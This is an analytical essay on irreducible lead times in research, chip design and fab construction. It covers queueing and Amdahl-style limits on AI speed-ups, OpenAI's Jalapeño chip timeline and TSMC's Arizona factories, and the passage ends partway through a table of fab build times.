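# Irreducible lead times in engineering, manufacturing and clinical development

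## Where the time in a project goes, and which part faster thinking can shorten

Lead time is the calendar time between starting or ordering something and having it ready for use. A new drug, a power station or a computer chip often takes years, and people spend only part of that time designing, calculating or deciding. They spend the rest waiting for a furnace to finish its cycle, a supplier to reach their order, enough patients to recover or relapse, or an agency to reply. Artificial intelligence already does some of the designing and calculating many times faster than people do. How much sooner a project finishes depends on how long it would still take if the thinking took almost no time.

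### The critical path and the floor

Planners work out how long a project must take by finding its critical path, which *Ten Best Practices*, part of a scheduling guide from the US Government Accountability Office, defines as the longest path through the sequence of activities. This path determines the earliest date the project can finish. Adding up all the waits would overstate the project's length, because many of them overlap. Activities off the critical path have float, meaning they can slip by some amount before the finish date moves.

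Suppose a new laboratory needs a building, which takes ten months, and a microscope, which arrives 14 months after it is ordered. Installing it in the finished building takes two more months, so the laboratory opens after 16 months and the building has four months of float. Software that took three months off the architects' work would not make the laboratory open any sooner. If the microscope arrived in eight months instead of 14, the laboratory would open four months sooner, not six, because the building would then take longer than the microscope. GAO's *Best Practice 6* tells managers to watch near-critical paths, such as the building here, for this reason.

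GAO's *Strategies for Recovery and Acceleration* lists standard ways to shorten a critical path, along with their side effects. Managers can add people and machines, which costs more and may bring in less experienced labour. They can split a long activity into pieces that run in parallel, or drop part of the scope. They can also overlap steps that would ideally be done in sequence, at some risk to quality. In a bolder form of overlapping, called at-risk work, a team starts the next step before the previous one has shown that it will be needed. If the previous step fails, the team loses the money it spent on the next one.

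Any given method has a minimum time that planning cannot shorten. In *Time as a Primary System Metric*, an essay on running factories, Krupka suggests estimating how far a factory is from that minimum by dividing the time in which something useful is happening to a product by the total time the product spends in the factory. A low ratio means that most of the lead time is slack.

### What people are waiting for

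Process time is the time during which a physical, chemical or biological process is running, such as concrete setting, cells dividing or a crystal growing. Extra staff and better planning do not shorten it. Changes to the process itself, such as a hotter oven or a faster-growing strain of cells, can shorten it up to the point where the product suffers.

Queue time is time spent waiting for a machine, factory slot, person or office that is busy with something else. It can be many times longer than process time. In the simplest textbook model, where jobs arrive at random and take random lengths of time, the average time from arrival to completion is the average length of a job divided by the share of time the machine is idle. If the machine is busy 80% of the time, a one-week job takes five weeks on average. At 95%, it takes 20. Variability causes as much of the delay as load does. Krupka points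 out that without any variability, jobs would not wait unless they arrived faster than the machine could handle them.

Krupka also describes a factory where the queue for one very expensive machine had grown so long that a manager was considering a second. The queue formed because a worker carried parts over in large batches to save trips. A new schedule for that worker saved $1 million. Faster thinking can supply this kind of planning. But where every supplier has sold its output for years ahead, a better schedule only changes who waits. The remedy is more capacity, which has its own lead time.

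Observation time is the time that must pass before enough has happened to measure. If 1% of a type of pump fails each year and an engineer needs to see 20 failures, a test of 1,000 pumps takes about two years and a test of 4,000 takes about six months. A larger test doesn't shorten the wait when the question is how things turn out after a fixed period. Learning how patients fare five years after an operation means waiting five years, and enrolling more patients only makes the answer more precise. A harsher test, or an early sign that stands in for the late outcome, can give an earlier answer, but both can mislead.

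Review time comes from an institution's procedures, deadlines and decisions. *What are the limits to biomedical research acceleration through general-purpose AI?* (Hebenstreit, Convalexius and colleagues, 2025) cites a finding that peer review, in which other scientists check a paper before a journal publishes it, took 17 weeks. Each reviewer spends about six hours on the work per round. A reviewer who could read instantly would therefore save only hours out of about four months, unless the editors also changed how they find reviewers, chase them and schedule decisions. Ethics approval takes between 50 and 138 days on average, according to the same paper. Institutions can shorten these waits by hiring or by rewriting their rules, so review time is in principle easier to reduce than the time cells take to divide, but an applicant can do little to reduce it by thinking faster.

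### The formula, and a three-year project

Hebenstreit and colleagues put the effect of faster work into one line:

total time = compressible time ÷ speed-up factor + fixed time

The speed-up factor is how many times faster AI does a task than people do. The paper's term is "acceleration factor", but engineers also use that for the faster ageing of parts under test. Where different kinds of work speed up by different amounts, the time for each is divided by its own factor.

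Their example is an invented biomedical project of 36 months, about the length of a doctorate. It has 24 months of mental work, such as reading, designing experiments, analysing data and writing, and 12 months in the laboratory. Three of the laboratory months are biological and fixed: cells or tumours grow at the speed they grow. For advanced AI the authors take a speed-up of 100 for the mental work and 25 for the laboratory work, figures from the upper end of their literature review that most of the eight researchers they surveyed thought too high for designing and running experiments. The sum is then

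24 ÷ 100 + 9 ÷ 25 + 3 = 0.24 + 0.36 + 3 = 3.6 months.

| Speed-up of thinking | Speed-up of laboratory work | Total, months | Fixed part of total |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | none | 36.0 | 8% |
| 2 | 2 | 19.5 | 15% |
| none | 25 | 27.4 | 11% |
| 100 | none | 12.2 | 25% |
| 100 | 25 | 3.6 | 83% |

With both speed-ups, the project runs ten times faster, and three months that were a small part of the original schedule now make up most of the total. Faster thinking alone gives only about a threefold gain, because the laboratory work still takes a full year. Increasing both speed-ups in the last row by another factor of ten, to 1,000 and 250, would cut the total only from 3.6 months to 3.06, a saving of about 16 days.

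Computer scientists know this pattern as Amdahl's law, after a 1967 result about computers with many processors. If some share of a job has to run in sequence, the greatest possible speed-up is one divided by that share, however many processors work on the rest. *The Novelty Bottleneck* (2026) applies the law to AI-assisted work, treating the part of a task that needs fresh human thought as the fixed share. In the 36-month project, the fixed share is one twelfth, so the greatest possible speed-up is twelvefold.

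The figure of 3.6 months is probably too low, even for someone who accepts both speed-ups. Hebenstreit and colleagues count ethics approval and publication as mental tasks, so they apply the hundredfold speed-up to those too. If peer review took up 17 of the original 24 months' weeks and kept its present pace, the total would be about seven and a half months. Hebenstreit and colleagues also leave out parallel work and time when a project stands still, and they expect the two omissions to partly cancel out. That seems fair at today's speed but is harder to believe at a hundredfold speed-up, because a month spent waiting for a delivery would still last a month even if the work before and after it shrank to days.

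### Fewer rounds

The formula accounts for how fast the thinking is but not how good it is. Suppose a team takes six months to build a machine, four months to find out why it fails and redesign it, and another six months to build it again. The project takes 16 months. If the team thinks 100 times faster, the four months shrink to little more than a day, but the project still takes 12 months. If the team instead gets the first build right, it doesn't need the redesign or the second build, and the project takes six months.

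An iteration is one full round of building, testing and correcting, and most of the waits come back with each one. So a better version of the formula for many projects would be

total time = number of iterations × (thinking time ÷ speed-up factor + waits in each iteration).

Very fast thinking can also reduce the first term if a team uses it to check a design far more thoroughly before building it. The size of the reduction is debatable, because some builds fail for reasons a good simulation would have caught, while others are meant to find out something nobody could have calculated. In *Machines of Loving Grace*, Dario Amodei argues that the speed of the outside world and the need to run some experiments in sequence may set a minimum that no amount of intelligence can lower.

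In a recent project, described in *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer*, Smith, Wong and colleagues connected GPT-5, an OpenAI language model since replaced by newer ones, to a robotic laboratory run by Ginkgo Bioworks. They wanted a cheaper recipe for making proteins in an extract of broken-up cells. GPT-5 used the results of each round of experiments to design the next. After six rounds, which took six months, the best recipe cost 40% less per gram of protein than the best published one.

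The reactions were meant to incubate for 20 hours, so six incubations in a row would take five days. By Krupka's measure, the project therefore took much longer than its minimum, though each round also required moving dozens of plates through shared instruments. Staff spent some of the remaining time reformulating stock solutions that the robots dispensed unevenly, buying reagents that GPT-5 had specified, and changing the DNA template and the way they prepared the extract. Incubation times could also differ from the planned 20 hours when the laboratory was busy with other work. In its account of the project, OpenAI calls iteration the bottleneck in much of life science and says that autonomous laboratories exist to remove that bottleneck. In this project a round still took about a month on average, even with a model designing the experiments and robots doing most of the handling.

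### Speed and throughput

The robots did increase throughput, the number of items finished in a given period. Over the six rounds the laboratory tested 29,527 different recipes, far more than people could have pipetted by hand. Throughput differs from speed, which is how soon any one item is done.

Little's law, a basic result about queues, is that the average number of items in progress equals throughput multiplied by lead time. A factory that finishes 100 machines a year, each taking three years to build, has about 300 in progress at any moment. Adding a second identical factory doubles the yearly output, but a customer whose machine enters production today still waits three years.

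Reports of AI and automation speeding up research often confuse higher throughput with faster individual experiments. Hebenstreit and colleagues describe an automated chemistry system that ran 688 experiments in eight days, where a person would have needed about half a day for each. That is roughly 40 times faster, but the system handled 16 samples at once and ran through the night, so no single reaction needed to go any quicker. Higher throughput can shorten a project by clearing a queue of experiments, or by speeding up a search if researchers can try all the candidates at the same time. It helps very little when each experiment depends on the result of the last. *The Novelty Bottleneck* mentions Gustafson's law, a counterpart to Amdahl's law that fits here, since extra capacity may be more useful for taking on additional problems in the same time than for finishing one problem sooner.

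### Irreducible by which method?

The minimum time a step takes depends on the method used. Hebenstreit and colleagues say they assume today's methods and don't consider replacing a biological experiment with a simulation, which is why their three-month minimum stays fixed. Replacing the procedure may eliminate a wait that no amount of planning could shorten.

To find out how long a new battery cell lasts, manufacturers charge and discharge it until its capacity drops to a set level. *Discovery Learning accelerates battery design evaluation* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) sets that level at 90% of the original capacity and puts the time for testing 123 large cells this way at 1,333 days. The paper's faster method runs about half of the cells for only 50 cycles, estimates from those cycles what is happening inside them, and uses a model to predict the lifetimes of all 123. This takes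 33 days, and the predictions are off by 7.2% on average.

The time it takes to cycle a battery to the end of its life is close to irreducible, but Zhang and colleagues looked for a way to estimate the lifetime without running the full test. Their method gives a prediction instead of a measurement, and a 7% error may be acceptable for choosing between designs but too large for a warranty. The model also had to be trained on older batteries that other laboratories had already worn out. Those were small cylindrical cells and the test used large flat ones, so the method carries over to new designs fairly well. It would have more trouble with a cell that fails in a new way and shows no sign of it in the first 50 cycles, and somebody would still have to run the long test once for that cell.

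## From chip design to working silicon: OpenAI's Jalapeño processor

Engineers design chips on computers, so faster thinking should help them a great deal. But after they send the finished design to a factory, a step called tape-out, they wait months for a chip they can test. OpenAI used AI to help design its first processor, Jalapeño, which recently went through both design and manufacturing.

Jalapeño runs trained AI models to answer users' requests, a job known as inference. OpenAI did the core design. Broadcom, an established chip company, helped turn that design into one the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC could produce.

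### Nine months or sixteen

OpenAI (2026) announced the chip in June 2026 and put the time from initial design to tape-out at nine months, which it believes is a record for advanced chips of this kind. Shan, Xie and Nanos (2026) count about 16 months in *OpenAI Jalapeño*, a report from the research firm SemiAnalysis. Both counts end with the tape-out in November 2025 but start at different points.

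Shan and colleagues count from mid-2024, when OpenAI began hiring the team. OpenAI counts from around February 2025, when its engineers began writing the chip's register-transfer-level (RTL) code, which specifies what each part of the circuit does in each clock cycle. ServeTheHome's *OpenAI Jalapeno Custom AI ASIC at Hot Chips 2026* (2026), live notes on OpenAI's conference talk in August, gives that starting point and dates the architecture concept to late 2024. OpenAI spent the seven months between the two starting points recruiting people and deciding what sort of chip to build. Lorica's *Inside OpenAI's First Chip* (2026), an interview with OpenAI's head of hardware, Richard Ho, also mentions a count of 19 months.

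Sixteen months is the better figure for a company that wants a chip but has no chip team, because engineers cannot write much of the code before they settle on an architecture. Nine months is a fairer measure of how quickly a team with AI tools can turn an architecture into a design ready for the factory. In its announcement, OpenAI also describes the nine months as running from design to "production", which is misleading because it still had only engineering samples nine months after tape-out.

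| Date | Stage |
|---|---|
| Mid-2024 | OpenAI starts hiring the team |
| Late 2024 | Architecture concept |
| About February 2025 | Engineers start writing RTL |
| November 2025 | Tape-out |
| About late May 2026 | Tests on real chips begin |
| Late August 2026 | OpenAI publishes first results; a second version is in the factory |
| End of 2026 | First deployment (planned) |
| Late 2027 | Most of the production volume (planned) |

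### What AI did in the design

According to OpenAI's *Jalapeño's first results show industry-leading speed and efficiency in AI inference* (2026), AI helped the team try different versions of the circuits and shortened the cycle of design, measurement and checking. Futurum's *Jalapeño in Nine Months* reports that Ho's engineers launch hundreds of AI agents to check the logic, make signals arrive on time and shrink the circuits. Ho says this is much less straightforward than having an agent write and test ordinary software.

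Some of the gains improved the chip rather than shortening the schedule. OpenAI told Shan and colleagues that AI had reduced the area of the matrix engine, which does most of the arithmetic in a language model, by 10%, and the area of another type of arithmetic unit by 8%. Smaller circuits leave room for more of them. The shorter loop also let engineers make major changes until the day they froze the RTL, according to ServeTheHome.

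AI's effect on the schedule is harder to estimate. In an interview summarised in *Behind OpenAI's 9-Month Chip* (2026), Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, said that a model was given components engineers had already optimised and searched for better settings, which made the components smaller and took weeks off the schedule. Weeks out of nine months is a useful saving but a small speed-up. AI probably saved time in checking the design too, though OpenAI's announcements give no estimate of how long the same team would have needed without it. OpenAI also credits Broadcom's expertise, and Shan and colleagues mention heavy spending, pragmatic design choices and a very strong team.

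Other chip designers may soon get similar help. In late November 2026, TSMC previewed a design kit that combines AI agents with its own manufacturing expertise (Shilov, 2026, *TSMC gives a sneap peak at AI Design Kit*). TSMC promises faster chip development, but so far this is only a target.

### From tape-out to a chip on the bench

To make a chip from a design file, a factory first needs masks, plates that each carry the pattern for one layer of the chip. A machine projects the pattern onto a wafer, a disc of silicon with room for dozens of large chips. In an industry survey that Semiconductor Engineering quotes, mask makers took about seven days to produce and ship one mask for the 28-nanometre generation of chips, and expected to need nine and a half for the newer 10- and 7-nanometre generations. At that rate, making 80 masks one after another would take two years, so mask shops work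 on many at once, and the factory can start on the bottom layers while the shop is still making masks for the top ones. The slowest step is drawing the pattern with an electron beam. A newer machine with 262,144 beams does this in ten hours, compared with 30 for an older one.

The factory then builds the chip layer by layer. For a typical layer, machines deposit a film, coat it with a light-sensitive material, expose it through the mask, etch away the unwanted parts and clean the wafer. An advanced chip needs 600 to 1,000 or more of these steps. The copper wiring goes on top of the transistors it connects, so a factory could not make all the layers at once, however many machines it had.

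After that, technicians test the chips on the wafer, cut them apart and package the good ones. Jalapeño's package holds a large computing chip, a smaller one for communication and stacks of fast memory, all mounted close together. A delay in any of these parts delays the package.

When OpenAI published its first results in late August 2026, the team had been testing physical chips for about three months, according to Shan and colleagues, which implies that the first chips arrived about six months after tape-out. ServeTheHome's notes don't quite fit this timeline, because they describe Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, as running in early 2026. If Codex was already running on the chip by March, manufacturing and packaging took at most four months. But OpenAI did not announce that it had samples in the laboratory until June, which fits the later date better.

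AI helped a great deal with software once the chips arrived. Each new AI model needs its own low-level programs to run well on a new processor, and OpenAI used Codex to get three models that weren't in its original plan running at high performance within two months. Some of the AI-written programs ran 1.5 to 1.8 times faster than versions written by human experts. Engineers can write such software before they have a chip, but they have to run it on one to find out how well it works.

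In August, OpenAI was still doing production qualification, which means checking that the chips last and that the factory can make them consistently. Part of this is observation time, since standard stress tests run for 1,000 hours, or about six weeks. Shan and colleagues expected OpenAI and its data-centre partners to keep collecting reliability data through January 2027, after the first planned deployment. OpenAI is therefore willing to install some chips before it has all the reliability data, which is a form of at-risk work.

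Large volumes will come later still. According to Axios' *OpenAI fires up "Jalapeño," its first homegrown AI chip* (2026), Broadcom expected the first commercial use by the end of 2026, while OpenAI said the real volume would come in 2027. Shan and colleagues put most of the output in late 2027. By early December 2026 neither company appeared to have announced that deployment had begun. Finished chips may also have to wait to be deployed. Millward's *Broadcom Q3 Results* (2026) reports that in September Broadcom's chief executive, Hock Tan, told investors the company could ship significantly more chips but wondered whether customers would deploy them on time. Tan was talking about Broadcom's whole AI business, not just Jalapeño.

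OpenAI planned to deploy the chip about 30 months after the first hires. If AI had done the nine months of detailed design instantly, 21 months would have remained. Even if hiring and architecture had also taken no time, OpenAI would have waited 13 months from tape-out to first deployment and about two years for most of the volume.

Not all of those 13 months are fixed. Nvidia taped out its Rubin processor in October 2025, a month before Jalapeño, and was starting to ship Rubin systems to customers ten months later, in August 2026. Nvidia's established suppliers and experience with many earlier chips may account for some of the difference, since OpenAI had never brought a chip to market.

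### How long a wafer spends in the factory

Chipmakers measure a factory's pace in days per mask layer. Semiconductor Engineering gives an average of 1 to 1.5 days, with 0.8 in the best factories. Its article, written before 7-nanometre production began, forecast 80 to 85 layers for that generation and perhaps 100 for 5-nanometre chips made without extreme ultraviolet light. Chipmakers have since adopted the technology, which can print fine patterns in fewer passes. That has held down the number of layers, while newer designs have pushed it up. For a 3-nanometre chip like Jalapeño, 80 to 100 layers seems reasonable.

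The total ranges from 64 days (80 layers at 0.8 days each) to 150 days (100 layers at 1.5 days each). *Rapidus bets on ultra-fast cycle time at 2nm* (van Gerven, 2025) gives a more recent figure of 120 days as typical for the 2-nanometre generation, or 1.2 days per layer if there are 100 layers. That figure comes from Rapidus, a Japanese start-up that wants to sell faster manufacturing and has a reason to make the usual wait look long. *The Future of Semiconductor Manufacturing* (Ishimaru), also written for Rapidus, puts the time to manufacture a wafer at nearly six months. For Jalapeño, 120 days looks more plausible, because the six months between tape-out and testing also had to cover the first masks, packaging and delivery.

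If a wafer goes through 1,000 steps in 120 days, each step takes an average of nearly three hours. The machine that exposes the wafer may need only about a minute. Some of the difference arises because wafers move in lots of 25, and none can leave a machine until the whole lot is done. A lot can therefore spend 45 minutes at a machine that needs a minute for each wafer. The biggest contributor, according to Semiconductor Engineering, is waiting between steps, mostly for a machine that is busy with other lots.

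### Why full factories are slow

The simple queueing model in the previous section assumed that jobs arrive at random and vary a lot in length. Kingman's formula, which the British mathematician John Kingman published in 1961, also covers steadier factories. For a single machine, it says that

average wait ≈ [u ÷ (1 − u)] × [(a² + s²) ÷ 2] × t

Here u is utilisation, the share of time the machine is busy, and t is the average time it takes to process a job. The middle term measures variability, where a is the variation in the gaps between arriving jobs and s is the variation in processing times, each given as the standard deviation divided by the average. Breakdowns raise s, because a job that arrives at a broken machine takes hours longer than usual.

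The table applies the formula to a job that takes one hour. A variability of 1 corresponds to the simple random model, and lower values describe steadier factories.

| Variability term | Wait at 80% utilisation | Wait at 95% utilisation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 hours | 19 hours |
| 0.5 | 2 hours | 9.5 hours |
| 0.25 | 1 hour | 4.75 hours |

Raising machine use from 80% to 95% multiplies the wait by 4.75 in every row but increases the factory's output by only 19%. Chipmakers often accept that trade because their machines are expensive and, as Tom's Hardware's *Rapidus fab roadmap examined* points out, a half-empty factory loses value as quickly as a full one. Waits in a real factory can also be shorter than those in the table. A large factory may have 50 exposure machines, and waits are much shorter when many machines share a queue, though they still climb steeply near full use.

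AI could help by reducing variability, perhaps by predicting breakdowns or releasing lots in a smoother order. Halving the variability at 95% utilisation cuts the wait from 19 hours to 9.5. But the factory could get the same result without new software by running at about 90.5% utilisation, which would reduce its output by less than 5%. A long wait in a chip factory is therefore partly a commercial choice, and a customer in a hurry could in principle pay for more spare capacity.

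An executive at ASML, which makes the exposure machines, told Semiconductor Engineering that a factory with very low utilisation can achieve the minimum production time, which is the sum of the processing times. Fewer exposures per layer would reduce that minimum.

### What a respin costs

A chip usually goes through these waits more than once, because engineers find a fault in the first version or want to improve it. The revised version is called a respin. In Siemens EDA's *The 2026 Functional Verification Study* (2026), a survey with Wilson Research Group, only 5% of respondents working on chips reported first-silicon success, meaning their chip needed no respin before production, down from 14.4% in 2024.

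The survey covered 320 people working on chips of this kind, so 5% is about 16 of them. Another 284 respondents worked on reprogrammable chips, which don't have to be manufactured again after a mistake. The drop since 2024 is unlikely to be due to chance, and Siemens EDA recruited participants the same way both times. But it changed its method before the 2024 survey, which weakens comparisons with earlier years. Designers of processors and AI accelerators made up a large part of the sample, and their chips are among the hardest to get right, so 5% may be too low for the industry as a whole. Siemens also sells software for checking chip designs.

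Siemens EDA does not claim to know why the success rate fell. Faulty logic is still a major cause of respins, but respondents also blamed firmware, security, power and timing. Chips now contain more processors and more software, which can interact in unexpected ways. Some teams already use AI to generate tests and track down bugs, but any benefit has been too small to stop the decline.

A second version of Jalapeño, called B0, was in the factory in late August 2026. It offers about 25% more performance per watt than the first version, A0, and engineers can trace what is happening inside it much more easily. A0 beat existing processors in OpenAI's tests, so B0 looks more like an improvement than a fix for a failed design, but it still has to go through manufacturing. If OpenAI sent it to the factory in June at the earliest and it takes six months, as A0 did, the first samples would arrive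 around December, when OpenAI plans to start deployment.

For a project with Jalapeño's timing, a full respin adds about six months from tape-out to new chips, plus the time to find the fault, fix it and test the result. Even if AI found and fixed each fault in a day, two respins would add about a year, which is longer than the nine months spent on detailed design. Avoiding one respin could therefore save almost as much time as cutting the design phase to a week.

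### Catching faults before tape-out

Engineers can look for faults by running the design on an emulator, a large machine full of programmable chips that behaves like the finished processor but runs far more slowly. If it is 1,000 times slower, one second of the processor's work takes about 17 minutes. That is still fast enough to start real software and find mistakes in how it works with the hardware, months before the factory could deliver a chip.

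OpenAI also has a simulator that predicts how fast programs will run on Jalapeño. Its predictions are within 5% of measurements on the real chip, according to Shan and colleagues, but a simulator can predict speed well and still miss a rare logical fault. An emulator reproduces a chip's logic but not its exact voltages, heat and manufacturing flaws, so some power and timing problems will show up only in silicon.

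Checking takes about half of project time in the Siemens EDA survey. Much of it consists of writing tests, running them and working out why they fail, which is the kind of work AI agents do well. Very fast AI may shorten chip projects most through better checking, which avoids respins. The survey doesn't show this yet, but many of its chips will have gone to the factory before the latest models existed.

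### Changing only the wiring

When a fault does reach the factory, engineers can sometimes fix it without starting again. Because the wiring goes on last, the factory can set aside some wafers that have transistors but no wiring. Designers also scatter spare transistors around the chip. If rewiring these can correct the fault, the factory makes new masks for the wiring layers only and uses them to finish the waiting wafers.

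Suppose the wiring is the last 40 of 100 layers. At 1.2 days per layer, the fix takes 48 days in the factory instead of 120, saving about ten weeks. Chipmakers have used this method for decades, but they have to pay in advance for wafers they may throw away, and it can't help when the transistors need to change. By the industry's usual convention, a new letter in a version's name means new transistor layers and a new number means only new wiring, so B0 was probably a full respin.

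### Jumping the queue

Letting urgent work go first is also established practice in factories. A priority lot, or hot lot, moves to the front of the line at each machine, which removes most of its queue time but none of its process time. The simple random model shows why factories limit the number of priority lots. Take a machine that is busy 95% of the time with one-hour jobs. If priority jobs use 5% of the machine's time, they wait about one hour instead of 19, and the other jobs wait 20. If priority jobs make up half the work, they still wait less than two hours, but the other jobs wait 36.

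A few engineering samples can therefore move quickly through a full factory with little disruption to other production. This helps with respins, where a team needs only a handful of chips to test a fix. A company that wants hundreds of thousands of chips would benefit little, because its own lots would soon queue behind each other.

### One wafer at a time

Rapidus wants to shorten the wait for every customer. In conventional factories, some machines, such as furnaces and cleaning baths, treat many wafers at once. If a furnace holds 100 wafers and a lot of 25 arrives every hour, the first lot waits three hours for the furnace to fill. The four lots then come out together and have to queue for the next machine. Rapidus avoids both problems by using machines that handle one wafer at a time at every step. It also collects data on each wafer, which Ishimaru expects AI to use to find defects sooner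 and suggest design changes.

The company's stated times are 50 days instead of the usual 120, and 15 days for priority lots. At 100 layers, 50 days would mean half a day per layer, well below the 0.8 days that Semiconductor Engineering gave for the best factories. For a chip like Jalapeño, the 50-day time would save ten weeks on the first version and another ten on each full respin.

These are targets. Rapidus started a pilot line in April 2025 at a new plant in Hokkaido, in northern Japan, and made a prototype transistor that behaved as expected. It plans mass production for the second half of its 2027 financial year. By mid-2026 it had not published the share of its chips that work, and no customer had committed to a large order, according to Tom's Hardware.

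A wafer that gets through the pilot line in 50 days would not prove much about a busy plant, because a new factory with few customers has short queues whatever machines it uses. Rapidus plans to grow from about 6,000 wafers a month to 25,000 within a year of starting production, and needs to fill that capacity to bring its costs down. The real test will be whether wafers still take 50 days when the factory is nearly full. Processing wafers one at a time removes the wait for a furnace to fill, but lots will still queue for busy machines.

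## Building a chip factory: TSMC in Arizona

Priority lots help one customer at the expense of others. When every suitable factory is full, making more chips in total requires building another factory, which takes years. TSMC has been building in Phoenix, Arizona, since 2021 and has announced dates for several factories there, so outsiders can work out roughly where the time goes.

### The first factory

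TSMC chose Phoenix in 2020 for what was then a $12 billion project, according to TSMC's page on its Arizona site. It started construction in April 2021 and aimed to start production in 2024. The first machines arrived in December 2022, and that month TSMC (2022) still planned to start production in 2024. The factory would use N4, a 4-nanometre process that TSMC already ran in Taiwan.

In July 2023 TSMC postponed mass production to 2025. It blamed a shortage of workers skilled in installing chip-factory equipment, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Semiconductor Fabrication Facilities Funded by the CHIPS Act* (2026). TSMC wanted to bring in workers from Taiwan, but local construction unions objected. The two sides settled in December 2023, when TSMC agreed to support a training programme and the unions accepted that some specialists would come from abroad.

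The delay was shorter than TSMC had expected. The factory reached high-volume production in the fourth quarter of 2024, according to SemiWiki's transcript of an investor call, about three and a half years after construction began. In *TSMC Announces Additional $100 Billion Investment In Arizona* (2026), the Arizona Commerce Authority, the state's development agency, says the factory's yield (the share of chips that work) is comparable to that of TSMC's factories in Taiwan.

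### The later factories

TSMC had started on a second factory by December 2022 and planned to make 3-nanometre chips there from 2026. In January 2024 it postponed production by at least a year, partly because of uncertainty about subsidies from the CHIPS Act, a 2022 law that set aside $39 billion for chip factories in the United States. In January 2026 TSMC told investors it was bringing the schedule forward to the second half of 2027 because of strong customer demand, according to SemiWiki. By October 2026 TSMC was installing machines and expected volume production in the third quarter of 2027, according to Zhang's *台积电法说会*, a Chinese transcript of that month's investor call.

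| Factory | Construction starts | Machines start to arrive | Volume production |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | April 2021 | December 2022 | Fourth quarter of 2024 |
| Second | By December 2022 | Autumn 2026 | Third quarter of 2027 (planned) |
| Third | Spring 2025 | September 2027 (planned) | By 2030 (planned) |
| Fourth | Spring 2026 | – | – |
| Fifth | December 2026 | – | – |

The date for the third factory's machines comes from *TSMC's Arizona expansion moves past initial hurdles* (Chen, 2026). If installation and testing take about a year, as TSMC plans for the second factory, the third could be in production by late 2028, well before the public target. TSMC broke ground on its fifth factory on 4 December 2026 without giving a production date, according to *TSMC breaks ground on its fifth Arizona fab* (GeekRadar, 2026).

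The second factory will take at least a year longer than the first, even though TSMC had learned a lot by then. According to GeekRadar, its structure was finished in 2025, so the building stood without production machines for at least most of a year. Contractors needed some of that time to fit it out, but TSMC was also waiting for money and demand.

### The steps, and which of them overlap

A company needs permits before it can build. State and local governments grant most environmental permits in the United States, and the federal Environmental Protection Agency issues fewer than 5%, according to CSIS's *What Environmental Regulations Mean for Fab Construction*. TSMC was applying for permits for its fourth Arizona factory in January 2026 and had begun early construction by late April, according to Phoenix Business Journal's *TSMC breaks ground on advanced packaging facility in north Phoenix*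 (2026). That suggests permitting took about three months, plus any preparation before January. TSMC started building the third factory within hours of receiving its permit, according to Wccftech's *TSMC Starts Building US Chip Factory Within Hours Of Receiving Permit*, so the permit was probably on the critical path. A company can finish the design and order machines while it waits for a permit, but it can't pour the main foundations.

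The foundations and structure take one to two years to build and have to keep vibration away from machines that print features a few nanometres across. Contractors then build the cleanroom, a huge hall with filtered air and pipes for gases and very pure water. The two steps overlap, because contractors can fit out one part of the building while they are still working on the rest. Rapidus broke ground in Hokkaido in September 2023 and received its first lithography machine, which projects the circuit pattern onto the wafer, in December 2024. It therefore took 15 months to build the structure and enough of the cleanroom to hold the machine. The same stage took 20 months at TSMC's first Arizona factory, and TSMC has allowed about 29 months for the third.

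ASML is the only company that makes the most advanced lithography machines, which use extreme ultraviolet light, and chipmakers usually order them a year or more ahead. One machine fills 40 freight containers (VerWey, 2021, *No Permits, No Fabs*) and takes months to install. ASML can build the machine while the customer builds the factory, so delivery delays the project only if the customer orders late or ASML has no free slots. In July 2026, an analyst on TSMC's earnings call said that ASML had just announced a capacity expansion for 2028 (*Q2 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call*, 2026). A chipmaker without a place in ASML's existing schedule may therefore have to wait 18 months or more.

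Engineers then begin process qualification, running test wafers and adjusting the machines until the results are consistent. Customers also have to check their own designs on the new line. Qualifying a line and starting to increase its output can take up to a year after installation, according to TrendForce's *TSMC Reportedly Accelerates Arizona 2nd Fab* (2025). Engineers can start qualification once they have one machine of each kind, before the rest are installed.

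Engineers can't get wafers through the factory much faster, though. If a wafer takes 120 days, they can complete three full rounds of testing and correction in a year. In a nearly empty factory, a wafer might take 60 days, which allows six rounds. Engineers also run wafers through a few steps at a time to get quicker answers. AI could help by finding the cause of a defect in minutes instead of weeks, but engineers would still have to process more wafers to learn whether the fix worked.

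### The climb to an acceptable yield

Early wafers from a new line have many defects. In the simplest model, where defects fall at random,

yield = e^(−A × D)

where A is the area of the chip in square centimetres and D is the number of fatal defects per square centimetre.

| Defects per cm² | Yield of a 1 cm² phone chip | Yield of an 8 cm² AI chip |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 61% | 2% |
| 0.1 | 90% | 45% |

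A line that is good enough for phone chips can therefore be useless for large AI processors, and a customer with a bigger chip has to wait longer for acceptable yields. The yields companies report also depend on the size of the circuit they measure. TSMC said on its July call that A14, a process it plans to bring into volume production in 2028, was yielding close to 90% on a 256-megabit memory circuit. At 90%, the model implies that a chip with ten times the area would yield only about 35%.

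C.C. Wei, TSMC's chairman and chief executive, says it takes one to two years to bring a new factory up to full output. Customers can buy the good chips during this period, while the yield is still rising.

### How long TSMC says it takes

Wei gave that estimate in April 2026, in TSMC's *Q1 2026 Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Co Ltd Earnings Call* (2026), where he also estimated that building the factory takes two to three years. The two estimates add up to three to five years. In July he gave five to seven years for a process such as A14, but that also includes inventing the process. He said several times that there are "no shortcuts".

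Wei gave his April estimate of the full three to five years when asked about Terafab, a chip factory planned by Elon Musk. As head of the leading manufacturer, Wei has a reason to make the business sound hard to enter. TSMC's own plans are sometimes faster. In October the company said it had decided to build another 3-nanometre factory in Tainan, in southern Taiwan, with volume production in the first half of 2028, only 15 to 20 months after the announcement. TSMC may have prepared the site earlier, and it already has trained staff and a working 3-nanometre process nearby. Still, three years is clearly not the minimum for an experienced company building another factory of the same kind at home.

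TSMC's proposed site in Texas, by contrast, has no existing factory, and the company expects to start production there about five years after its November 2026 filing (Downing, 2026, *TSMC’s $22.6 billion Texas plan wouldn’t make 2nm-or-better chips until 2031*).

### Permits, labour or experience?

VerWey found that 635 factories built on new sites between 1990 and 2020 took an average of 682 days to go from the start of construction to the start of production.

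| Country | Factories started in the 1990s: average days | Factories started in the 2010s: average days | Number of projects, 1990s and 2010s |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 665 | 918 | 55 and 22 |
| Taiwan | 610 | 642 | 27 and 27 |

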